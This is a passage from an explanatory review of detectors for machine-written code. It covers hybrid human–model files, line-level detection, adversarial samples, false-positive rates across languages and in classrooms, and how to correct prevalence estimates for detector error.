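| Completion | Continues the file from its opening lines | The opening |
| Gap filling | Writes missing parts to fit the code around them | Everything outside the gaps |
| Refactoring | Reorganises the code in place | Most lines, in scattered pieces |
| Full rewrite | Reads the file and writes its own version | Little or nothing |

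DroidCollection uses every method except refactoring in place, and Xu and colleagues use all four. For completion and gap filling, they choose the AI ratio (the share of lines the model wrote) in advance. To get a ratio of about 0.3 from a 100-line file, the program might keep the first 70 lines and ask a model for the rest. If the model writes 70 lines instead of 30, the ratio is 0.5 and the program tries again. Gap-filled files have one, two, three, five or eight gaps.

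This spreads the ratios evenly from 0.05 to 1, which helps researchers see how the ratio affects detection, but the ratios in real files are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Refactored files have no target ratio. In 177 of the 1,899 refactored files in the test set, the model changed fewer than one line in 20.

### How HybridCodeAuthorship assigns each line

Patterson and colleagues put each of their CodeSearchNet files through four steps:

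1. The program picks a percentage from 10% to 100% and asks a model to choose about that share of the file's meaningful lines. The chosen lines must form self-contained pieces, such as a whole loop.
2. The model deletes each piece and leaves a comment that describes what the code did, without dictating one way to write it.
3. The model reads the file with these comments and returns a complete file, with new code in their place.
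4. A diff, a program that compares two versions of a file line by line, labels the lines that survive from the original as human and all new lines as AI.

The team ran the process with GPT-OSS-120b, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. At least one model completed it for 4,196 files, which gave 10,488 versions with 2.8 million lines. The team left a random 10% of files unchanged so that a detector couldn't rely on every file containing machine-written lines.

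The diff labels 17% of the lines as AI. If the models had replaced as much code as the program requested, the share would have been about a third. Models often ignored the requested percentage, but the diff may also have missed some of their work. Take the human-written vowel counter from earlier, and suppose that step 2 replaces its loop with the comment "count the vowels in s, in either case, and keep the total in n". The model might return:

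```python
def vowels(s):
    # y doesn't count
    n = 0
    for char in s:
        if char.lower() in "aeiou":
            n += 1
    return n
```

The model wrote all three lines of the loop and added an apostrophe to the person's comment. The diff labels "n += 1" as human because the same line is in the original, and it labels the comment as AI because one character changed. Indentation can cause larger errors. If a model puts ten human-written lines inside a new "if" statement, all ten move to the right, and a diff that compares exact lines labels them as AI. Xu and colleagues avoid these problems in completed and gap-filled files because their program records where it inserted the model's text.

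Patterson and colleagues wanted the process to resemble a developer asking an assistant for one piece of code at a time. The surrounding code comes from real projects, but a person had already written the missing piece and built the rest of the file around it. In real work, that piece usually doesn't exist yet. Patterson and colleagues point out that developers also edit what an assistant suggests, but their process has no editing step. Of the mixed files, 29% passed a unit test, compared with 39% of the originals, and some failed with new kinds of error, such as undefined names. A developer would probably fix many of these errors before saving the change.

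### DroidDetect on single lines

DroidDetect seems to have flagged almost every line in HybridCodeAuthorship, whichever model had written the code. These are its results on nontrivial lines, which leave out blank lines and the like:

| Generator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.266 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.200 | 0.986 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.064 | 0.993 |

When a detector flags nearly every line, its precision is close to the share of lines that are machine-written. The differences in precision therefore mostly reflect how much code each model replaced (very little, for Llama 4 Scout) and are weak evidence of whose code is easier to detect.

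On longer chunks of code by one author, DroidDetect's recall fell to between 53% and 89%, and its precision never exceeded 14.4%. AIGCode Detector's best F1 of 0.56 isn't comparable with these figures, because it seems to be an average over both classes.

A detector has more code to judge when it scores a whole file. When Xu and colleagues scored the benchmark by file, without training on it, DroidDetect had an AUROC of 0.712. Their own line-scoring detector reached 0.786 and caught 19.1% of the mixed files at a 1% false-positive rate.

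In the same test, the likelihood statistic log-rank had an AUROC of 0.007, which casts some doubt on these figures. It scored nearly every purely human file as more machine-like than nearly every mixed one, so reversing the score would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the human files contain a lot of boilerplate. That could be true of some of them, because 1,904 files (18%) have no AI lines and the random sample accounts for only about 10% of all files. But the random sample, which is roughly half of the human group, should resemble the mixed files. A hidden difference in how the files were prepared or scored seems more likely, and it could have affected the other detectors too.

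### Dilution and imitation

Xu and colleagues' own test files come from current models and show how the kind of mixing affects detection. Their block detector scores eight lines at a time and averages the results over the file. The first four columns of figures are macro F1 scores, and all the results are at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Kind of file | Flags nothing | DroidDetect | Likelihood ratio | Block detector | Share the block detector catches |
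|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from a specification | 33.3 | 82.9 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 74.0% |
| Full rewrite | 35.9 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 65.9% |
| Refactored | 36.4 | 54.9 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 30.9% |
| Completed | 38.6 | 43.7 | 50.0 | 60.8 | 25.5% |
| Gaps filled | 39.8 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 11.2% |

The best scores are about 90 on files that a model wrote in full, 61 on partial files that it completed and 50 on files in which it filled gaps. Full rewrites are again nearly as easy to detect as files written from a specification, so the difficulty depends on how much human text remains.

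Xu and colleagues give two reasons why code written partly by a model is harder to detect. A detector that averages over a whole file mixes evidence from the model's lines with evidence from the person's. The model also copies the names and layout of the surrounding code, so each line it writes is weaker evidence that a model wrote it.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two combine. A detector flags files with an average score above 0.0116. Human-written tokens average −0.010, while machine-written tokens average 0.030 when a model writes alone but only 0.015 when it imitates the code around it.

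| Share of tokens from the model | File score without imitation | File score with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.030 − 0.4 × 0.010 = 0.014 | 0.6 × 0.015 − 0.4 × 0.010 = 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.030 − 0.8 × 0.010 = −0.002 | 0.2 × 0.015 − 0.8 × 0.010 = −0.005 |

The detector flags only the first file. The model would have to write 54% of a file for the detector to flag it, and imitation raises that threshold to 86%.

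The real results also improve as the AI ratio rises. Across completed, refactored and gap-filled files, the detectors caught these shares at a 1% false-positive rate:

| AI ratio | Likelihood ratio | Block detector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 17.8% | 18.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 17.6% | 22.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| 0.8 or more | 27.0% | 48.0% |

Dilution can explain the general rise but not the low figures in the last row. A person wrote at most a fifth of the lines in those files, yet the likelihood ratio detected only 27.0% of them, compared with 79.4% of files written from a specification. Imitation probably explains much of the difference, and licence headers may explain some of it, because they remain at the top of completed files but are missing from files written from a specification.

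Another experiment removes dilution altogether. Xu and colleagues scored only the machine-written lines of completed and gap-filled files, and compared them with the same range of lines in the human originals. A user couldn't do this, because it requires knowing which lines the model wrote. The table groups files by the median length of their machine-written stretches, not counting blank lines, and gives the likelihood ratio's AUROC:

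| Typical stretch | Whole file | Machine-written lines only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 lines or fewer | 0.510 | 0.560 |
| 5 to 9 lines | 0.561 | 0.654 |
| 10 to 24 lines | 0.630 | 0.771 |
| 25 lines or more | 0.775 | 0.888 |

Giving the detector the location of the machine-written code helps most with longer stretches. Stretches of four lines or fewer contain so little evidence that the detector scores not far above chance even when given their exact location. Stretches of 25 lines or more contain plenty of tokens, but their AUROC of 0.888 is still below the 0.964 for files written from a specification. This gap again suggests imitation, although the two figures compare the machine-written code with different human code.

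### Finding the machine-written lines

The block detector is meant to find which parts of a file a model wrote. It describes each block with 88 measurements, including the average likelihood ratio and how the block differs from its neighbours and from the rest of the file. A small neural network then processes the blocks in order and estimates how likely each one is to be machine-written.

Contrast within a file helps with completed files, where the block detector catches 25.5% and the likelihood ratio catches 12.0%. Part of the gain may come from the training data, because the block detector was trained on 1,582 mixed files and their human originals, while the likelihood ratio was trained only on single-author files.

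Xu and colleagues built a similar detector for single lines. The last column below is the F1 score of a program that flags every line, calculated from the share of lines that a model wrote:

| Kind of file | AUROC, lines | F1, lines | F1 if every line is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 0.927 | 85.2 | 68.3 |
| Gaps filled | 0.695 | 58.7 | 62.4 |
| Refactored | 0.599 | 48.0 | 50.1 |

The line detector works well only on completed files, where the model's code forms one long stretch at the end. On gap-filled and refactored files it can rank lines to some extent, but its F1 is lower than flagging every line would give. Detection on eight-line blocks has the same problem at the team's threshold. Its F1 on gap-filled files is 45.8, while flagging every block would give 78.0. The detectors also were not trained on refactored files. The typical machine-written stretch in their training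 data was 20 lines long, compared with two in refactored files.

Even the result for completed files may be too high. More than half of the mixed training files were completions, so a detector could learn that the model's part usually comes last. To check for this, Xu and colleagues removed the position measurements from a version of the block detector with 16-line blocks, and its AUROC on completed files fell by only 0.005. But that AUROC measures how well the detector separates mixed files from human ones, and position helps little with that because human files have endings too. Position would help much more in ranking the lines within a mixed file. The network could also still infer position from the order in which it reads the blocks.

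False alarms are also far more common for lines than for files. On code from repositories created before 2022, the line detector flagged 17.3% of lines, and the block detector flagged 9.9% of eight-line blocks. The files average about 100 lines, so a typical human-written file would have about 17 lines flagged as machine-written. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but also miss more of the model's lines. Averaging over the file cancels many of these errors, and the same two detectors wrongly flag less than 1% of files at their stricter file-level thresholds.

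### Repairs and rewrites

A model that fixes a bug may leave nearly all of a person's program in place, though MultiAIGCD labels the result AI-generated. Demirok and colleagues trained detectors separately on programs written from scratch, repairs of programs that crashed and repairs of programs that printed the wrong answer. CodeBERTa, a smaller relative of CodeBERT, had these true-positive and false-positive rates:

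| What the model did | Java, TPR | Java, FPR | Python, TPR | Python, FPR | Go, TPR | Go, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote from scratch | 99.1% | 3.3% | 94.7% | 6.0% | 96.3% | 8.3% |
| Fixed a crash | 75.9% | 14.4% | 62.5% | 14.6% | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Fixed wrong output | 76.7% | 16.5% | 77.3% | 23.5% | 75.6% | 14.7% |

Both kinds of error increased, even though the detector had trained on repairs. The human class contains programs like the ones the models repaired, so almost the same code can appear under both labels. For crashed Python programs, CodeBERTa's F1 was 0.719, about the same as a detector that flags everything would get. CodeBERTa was still better than such a detector, which would wrongly flag every human-written answer.

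The size of the drop also depends on the generator. CodeBERTa caught 98.3% of the Python programs that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from scratch but only 48.1% of the crashed programs it repaired. For GPT-4o, the figures were 99.6% and 70.7%. Qwen may have made smaller changes, leaving less evidence to find.

Full rewrites cause the opposite error. In Task 3 of AICD Bench, ModernBERT classified 58.1% of hybrid samples as fully machine-written, and most of those were the Llama rewrites of human programs. A rewrite may keep little of the human's code, leaving a detector few signs of a second author.

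ModernBERT had a macro F1 of 61.65 on this task, and the other five encoders scored between 52 and 56. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat every trained detector on the benchmark's two-label task but scored only 28.14 on this one, where guessing scores 20.34. The distinction between hybrid and machine-written code depends partly on the benchmark's own definitions, and a general model has no examples to learn them from.

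To see what the detectors had learned, Orel and colleagues examined which tokens pushed predictions towards "hybrid". These included text that resembled documentation, fragments of shell commands, repeated imports and small tests. The researchers interpret these as signs of mixed style. But a person working alone can easily write a file with all of them, so the detectors may instead have learned which kinds of program appear in the hybrid class.

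*mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* describes a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder model with 14 billion parameters that came fifth of 32 in the four-class subtask, with a macro F1 of 68.6 against 48.1 for the CodeBERT baseline. When the team analysed the model's errors on separate data from DroidCollection, the hybrid class had the lowest F1, and the most common confusion was between hybrid and machine-written code.

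### Samples made to look human

Some benchmarks also include adversarial samples. Orel and colleagues measured how well detectors recognised those in DroidCollection, testing the detectors both as released and after training on the collection. The table gives recall for each class, so a recall of 0.65 for human-written code means the detector wrongly flagged 35% of it. M4 is a detector for prose.

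| Detector | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSniffer | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| M4 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| CoDet-M4 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| DroidDetect, smaller | – | 0.92 | – | 0.93 |
| DroidDetect, larger | – | 0.92 | – | 0.98 |

Training made all three older detectors better at telling adversarial samples from human-written code, although two of them caught fewer adversarial samples afterwards. Before training, CoDet-M4 flagged 63% of adversarial samples and 62% of human-written ones, so it could barely tell them apart. After training, it flagged 51% and 4%. GPTZero, tested only as released, did worse than chance, flagging 10% of adversarial samples and 47% of human-written ones.

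DroidDetect's recall of 0.92 shows that the adversarial samples still contain detectable patterns. Orel and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of adversarial training data solves the problem. Their results are only indirect evidence for this, because they don't include a version of DroidDetect trained without the adversarial samples. The older detectors still missed between a third and a half of these samples after training on DroidCollection, so the choice of model or training method may matter as much as the data.

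The recovery may also be limited to the kinds of adversarial code in DroidCollection. The training and test samples came from the same methods and many of the same generators, so a detector could learn the traces those methods leave. DroidDetect's accuracy fell sharply on code from a new domain, and a new way of imitating human code could have a similar effect. Someone trying to avoid detection can also keep switching to methods that a released detector has not been retrained on. Testing on a kind of adversarial sample excluded entirely from training would better show how well the recovery carries over.

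## From benchmark scores to verdicts on real code

A detector's precision is the chance that a file it flags is machine-written. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of machine-written files in the collection it checks.

### What a flag on one file means

Xu and colleagues' block detector caught an average of 48.4% of the files in which a model was involved, across six kinds of test file, at a 1% false-positive rate. If a model was involved in 100 of 1,000 files, the detector would flag about 48 of those and 9 of the 900 human-written ones, so 84% of its flags would be right. If a model was involved in only 10, it would flag about 5 of those and 10 of the 990 human-written ones, so only 33% of its flags would be right.

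Bayes' rule gives the general formula. With q for the prevalence, the chance that a flagged file is machine-written is

q × TPR / (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR)

Many detectors have much higher false-positive rates. Yu (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Code in Student Programming Learning Using Pre-trained Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Göttingen, built a detector for students' C programs. It wrongly flagged 9 of 100 student submissions, and its reported precision implies that it caught 46 of 60 ChatGPT programs, or 77%. The table gives the chance that a flag is right for both detectors:

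| Prevalence | TPR 48%, FPR 1% | TPR 77%, FPR 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | 84% | 49% |
| 30% | 95% | 79% |
| 50% | 98% | 90% |

Yu's detector catches far more machine-written code, but its flags are less reliable at every prevalence. It wrongly flagged 9 of 100 human-written files, so its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. At 10% prevalence, the chance that a flag is right could then be anywhere from 34% to 63%.

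The block detector's reliability also depends on the kind of machine-written code. If models had only filled gaps in human-written files, it would catch 11.2% of those files, and at 10% prevalence only 55% of its flags would be correct. Unflagged files can't be assumed to be human-written either, since at 50% prevalence about a third of the files that the block detector doesn't flag would be machine-written.

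The prevalence of LLM-generated code is usually the hardest number to find. It should be the share within the group the file came from, such as all submissions for one assignment, so the published shares for GitHub are of little help. Two teachers who start from different guesses can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same flag.

### Several flags on one student's work

A second flag adds as much evidence as the first only if the detector's errors on the two files are independent. Suppose a student hands in two files, and there is a 10% chance that a model wrote both and a 90% chance that the student did. If the detector flags 48% of machine-written files and 1% of human-written ones, one flag raises the chance of machine authorship to 84%. Two flags would raise it to 99.6% if the errors were independent.

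But the same person's files share habits of naming, layout and commenting, so a detector that is wrong about one file is more likely to be wrong about the next. In an extreme case, 2% of honest students write in a style that the detector flags half the time, and it never flags the others. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but the chance that an honest student gets two flags is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, which is 50 times what it would be if the errors were independent. The chance of machine authorship after two flags is then 84%, the same as after one.

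In a class of 500 honest students with 13 assignments each, about 60 students would get at least one flag if the detector's errors were independent, but only about four would get two or more. In the extreme case, the same number of flags would all fall on ten students. Each would have six or seven, and they would look like the most obvious cheats in the class.

Real detectors probably fall between these cases. A second detector helps less if it relies on the same features as the first. Evidence from outside the file, such as its edit history, should help more, because a student whose style resembles a model's has no particular reason to paste in 40 lines at once.

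### False positives on code from real projects

The 1% in these calculations comes from the benchmark's own human-written files. Xu and colleagues tested four versions of their detector, with thresholds set on other data, on the 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The four versions flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of these files, which is still below 1%, but the rate for single lines was 17.3%.

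The rates also differ between languages. The table gives the percentage of files that each version wrongly flagged in every language with at least 100 files, starting with the language that has the worst single rate:

| Language | Likelihood ratio | Average over lines | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 16 | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dart | 0.00 | 1.18 | 3.53 | 4.31 | 255 |
| Objective-C | 1.88 | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 213 |
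| C | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.51 | 2.21 | 1,721 |
| Swift | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 173 |
| JavaScript | 0.86 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 4,545 |
| C# | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 0.17 | 1,190 |
| PHP | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1,125 |
| Ruby | 1.23 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 652 |
| Go | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 614 |
| TypeScript | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 797 |
| Rust | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 133 |
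| Lua | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 140 |
| C++ | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 861 |
| Java | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 3,173 |
| Python | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 3,038 |
| Shell | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 382 |
| Kotlin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 154 |
| *All files* | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 19,445 |

The version with 16-line blocks has the lowest overall false-positive rate, 0.55%, but also the highest rate for any single language, 4.31% for Dart. If it caught 48% of machine-written Dart files, and 10% of all Dart files were machine-written, 55% of the files it flagged would be machine-written, compared with 84% at the nominal false-positive rate. Xu and colleagues warn that a single threshold for everyone disadvantages programmers who use less common languages.

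JavaScript and Objective-C have above-average false-positive rates in all four versions, but the results for most other languages vary by version. The likelihood ratio flagged no Dart files but had its highest rates on Objective-C, Swift and PHP. A team that switches versions therefore changes which programmers it wrongly accuses, even if the overall rate stays the same.

The rates for languages with few files are imprecise. Dart's 4.31% represents 11 files, and Kotlin's true rate could be nearly 2% even though its measured rate is zero. The 2.21% for C is more reliable because it represents 38 files out of 1,721.

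These results are for the strict threshold. At the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the development data, the four versions flagged between 4.7% and 10.0% of the old files, and the version that averages over lines flagged 14.3% of the old JavaScript files.

Human code in old repositories may not represent what people write now. Programmers have since read a great deal of generated code, and some have probably picked up its habits, such as commenting every step. Languages and libraries have also changed. Both changes would tend to make current human code look more machine-written, so the false-positive rate today could be higher than the measured one. The test files also come from public projects, whereas a beginner's homework is shorter and follows a set task. Teachers could better test a detector on programs that students write in supervised exams without access to a model, although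 students write differently under time pressure.

### Evidence from classrooms

Early tests of detectors for teachers mostly used code from websites. In *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024) collected 5,069 Python problems with human solutions, mainly from LeetCode and the data-sharing site Kaggle. They created 13 variants of ChatGPT's answers, for example by asking it to leave out comments or mimic a human. They tested five detectors made for prose, including GPTZero and DetectGPT, and all did poorly. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Orenstrakh and colleagues compared 124 student submissions from before ChatGPT with 40 ChatGPT samples, and found that eight public detectors were much less accurate on code.

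Companies that sell detectors publish accuracy figures, but these are unverified until someone tests the product on the kind of code a teacher would give it. Even a correct figure can mislead. Yu tested GPTZero on 60 ChatGPT programs and 300 student submissions from before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero was 84.4% accurate but caught only 5 of the 60 ChatGPT programs, and a detector that flagged nothing would have been 83.3% accurate. DetectGPT caught 26.7% of the ChatGPT programs and, judging by its accuracy, also flagged about 28% of the students' work.

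Yu also ran both tools on 5,000 submissions from before ChatGPT. At its default threshold, DetectGPT had a false-positive rate of 97.15%, presumably among the files it could score. Yu raised the threshold until DetectGPT flagged 247 files, or 4.94% of the total. But DetectGPT gave no verdict on 64% of the files, mostly because they were too short, so the 247 were 13.8% of the files that got a verdict. GPTZero gave no verdict on 38% and wrongly flagged 1.74% of the rest. A teacher comparing false-positive rates should therefore check whether they include files without a verdict.

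The most detailed classroom study looks at how students write their code as well as at the finished code. In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) studied a C programming course at Purdue University, where the system saves a copy of students' code every time they compile it. Their program, Argus, gives points for language features that haven't been taught and for styles that don't fit the course's conventions. It also gives points for finishing unusually fast and for bursts of at least 30 new lines, added at 15 or more per minute.

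The team scored 42,695 submissions from six spring semesters with the same instructor and similar assignments, then compared each student's average score with the results of supervised written exams:

| Spring | Mean score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.161 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near 0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near 0 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

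In 2026, three staff members each spent about eight hours reviewing the highest-scoring students. They found strong evidence of model use for 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first exam (45.7%). The 267 averaged 61.9% on the exams, compared with 73.5% for the others.

The low scores in 2020 and 2022 and the growing gap in exam results make it very likely that many students in the 2026 class used models. They are weaker evidence about any one student, because a few students can score high even when the class average is close to zero. The highest scores in earlier semesters were between 40 and 45, several times the 2026 average. Racovan and colleagues list innocent causes of high scores, such as earlier programming experience, retaking the course, or pasting in code drafted in another editor.

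The reviewers found too little evidence against 4 of the 150 students ranked highest by the score. Either the bursts came from text copied out of the assignment, or the student consistently used features the course hadn't taught, as an experienced programmer would. But 4 in 150 isn't a false-positive rate, because the reviewers didn't know who had really used a model and worked down a list ranked by the score, starting with the most extreme cases. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4% on the exams, not far below the unflagged students, while those with five averaged 59.0%. Students who used a model only once may have learned nearly as much as the others, or some of the single flags may have been mistakes.

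Moving Argus to another course would probably take considerable work, because its indicators depend on what the current course teaches and when. Racovan and colleagues also found that saved intermediate versions often reveal more than the final submission, and that some students' scores drop sharply just before the deadline, apparently because the students remove suspicious parts.

### Estimating how much code is machine-written

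Someone who wants to know how much of a large collection is machine-written doesn't need to be right about each file. The flagged share f consists of the machine-written files that the detector catches and the human-written files that it wrongly flags:

f = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Solving for the prevalence gives

q = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 10% of a collection, the share of machine-written code in that collection depends on the detector's true-positive rate. The share is 0.09 / 0.47, or 19%, if the true-positive rate is 48%, but only 0.09 / 0.89, or 10%, if the rate is 90%.

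Yu's data can be used to roughly correct the share of flagged submissions for detector errors. The detector flagged 7.69% of the submissions from December 2021, and nearly all of those flags must be wrong because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. After ChatGPT's release, it flagged 20.13%. With a false-positive rate of 7.69% and a true-positive rate of 77%, the estimated share of LLM-generated submissions is about 18%, so the false positives and the misses nearly cancel out. The main weakness of this estimate is that the 77% comes from 60 ChatGPT programs, and students may have used other models.

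Correcting the figures in a study of GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories exposes larger problems. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined five detectors made for prose and applied them to files changed between 2022 and mid-2025. They interpret the shares flagged, which ranged from 25.42% for Java to 45.43% for TypeScript, as rates of AI adoption.

They had validated the combined detector on about 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010 and as many files that 11 models had generated. On the 70% of this data held out for testing, it had an accuracy of 0.718 and a recall of 0.722. Since the classes were the same size, its false-positive rate was about 28.6%. Applying the formula to their results gives:

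| Files | Flagged | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.43% | 39% |
| C | 27.33% | −3% |
| Java | 25.42% | −7% |
| Configuration and data | 9.65% | −43% |

A negative prevalence is impossible, so the error rates from the benchmark can't hold for all these files. The detector must wrongly flag far fewer than 28.6% of configuration files, and it may wrongly flag far more than 28.6% of TypeScript files. The benchmark can't be used to check the TypeScript rate, because its human-written files date from 2010 or earlier and TypeScript didn't appear until 2012. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to how willing developers are to use models, but different false-positive rates would produce the same pattern.

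The timing is also odd, because the flagged share for languages such as C, Rust and Java peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and fell to about 19% in early 2023, just after it. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers tried the tools, were disappointed and later came back. It seems at least as likely that the kinds of human-written files being edited changed.

In their July 2026 study of eight repositories, Ji and colleagues had no labelled files to validate their code detector. They used DetectCodeGPT, which inserts random spaces and line breaks into code and measures how much the code's likelihood changes, and took the threshold from the detector's original dataset of GitHub projects. To check how much the threshold mattered, they raised and lowered it by 20%. At the lower setting, the detector flagged more than 90% of the code in every repository.

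Even at the original threshold, the detector flagged 82.16% of the October 2021 code in Go-github, a Google library. Very little of that code can have been machine-written. Ji and colleagues attribute the high early figures partly to test code, which is repetitive and full of fixed data, so adding spaces hardly affects its likelihood. They treat the 2021 figures as a baseline and look only at the change since then.

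But subtracting a baseline false-positive rate doesn't make the estimate reliable. Go-github's flagged share fell to 69.62% by 2025, below the baseline of 82.16%. If the false-positive rate had stayed the same and the detector flagged machine-written code more often than human-written code, the estimated share of machine-written code would be negative. Either the repository's human-written code changed, or the detector flags newer machine-written code less often than human-written code. If the detector does, adding machine-written code would lower the flagged share.

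Tests by Xu and colleagues suggest that the second explanation is possible. On whole files from 2026 models, DetectCodeGPT had an AUROC of 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. When a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates are nearly equal, the share of code it flags indicates almost nothing about how much is LLM-generated.

In one repository, Act, the share of code flagged as machine-written rose instead, from 10.64% in 2021 to 22.19% in 2025. With the 2021 share as the false-positive rate, the 2025 prevalence of machine-written code would be 15% if the detector caught 90% of it and 29% if it caught half. The study didn't measure the true-positive rate, so it can't narrow this range.

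### When the error rates change

A trend is reliable only if both error rates stay the same or someone measures them again. In this invented example, the false-positive rate stays at 1%, but newer models are harder to detect:

| Year | True prevalence | TPR | Flagged | Corrected with year 1's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 48% | 10.4% | 11% |
| 3 | 40% | 24% | 10.2% | 10% |

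The true prevalence quadruples, while the flagged share and the corrected estimate barely change. The opposite error occurs if human code starts to look more like LLM-generated code. With a prevalence of 10% and a true-positive rate of 48%, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% raises the flagged share from 5.7% to 9.3%. A correction that still used the 1% rate would wrongly show prevalence rising from 10% to 18%.

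Researchers can update the true-positive rate by generating new samples with the models and tools developers now use, or by collecting code that agents have signed, although neither fully represents the machine-written code in a repository. Updating the false-positive rate is harder, because it requires recent code from the same kind of project that is certain to be human-written. Supervised exams can provide such code for a programming course, but open-source projects have no equivalent. An estimate of the machine-written share for 2026 should therefore come with a range of plausible false-positive rates. When a detector flags few files, that range can affect the estimate more than any other factor. For example, if a detector flags 2% of a collection and catches 48% of machine-written files, the estimated share of machine-written files is about 2% if the false-positive rate is 1%, and zero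 if it is 2%.
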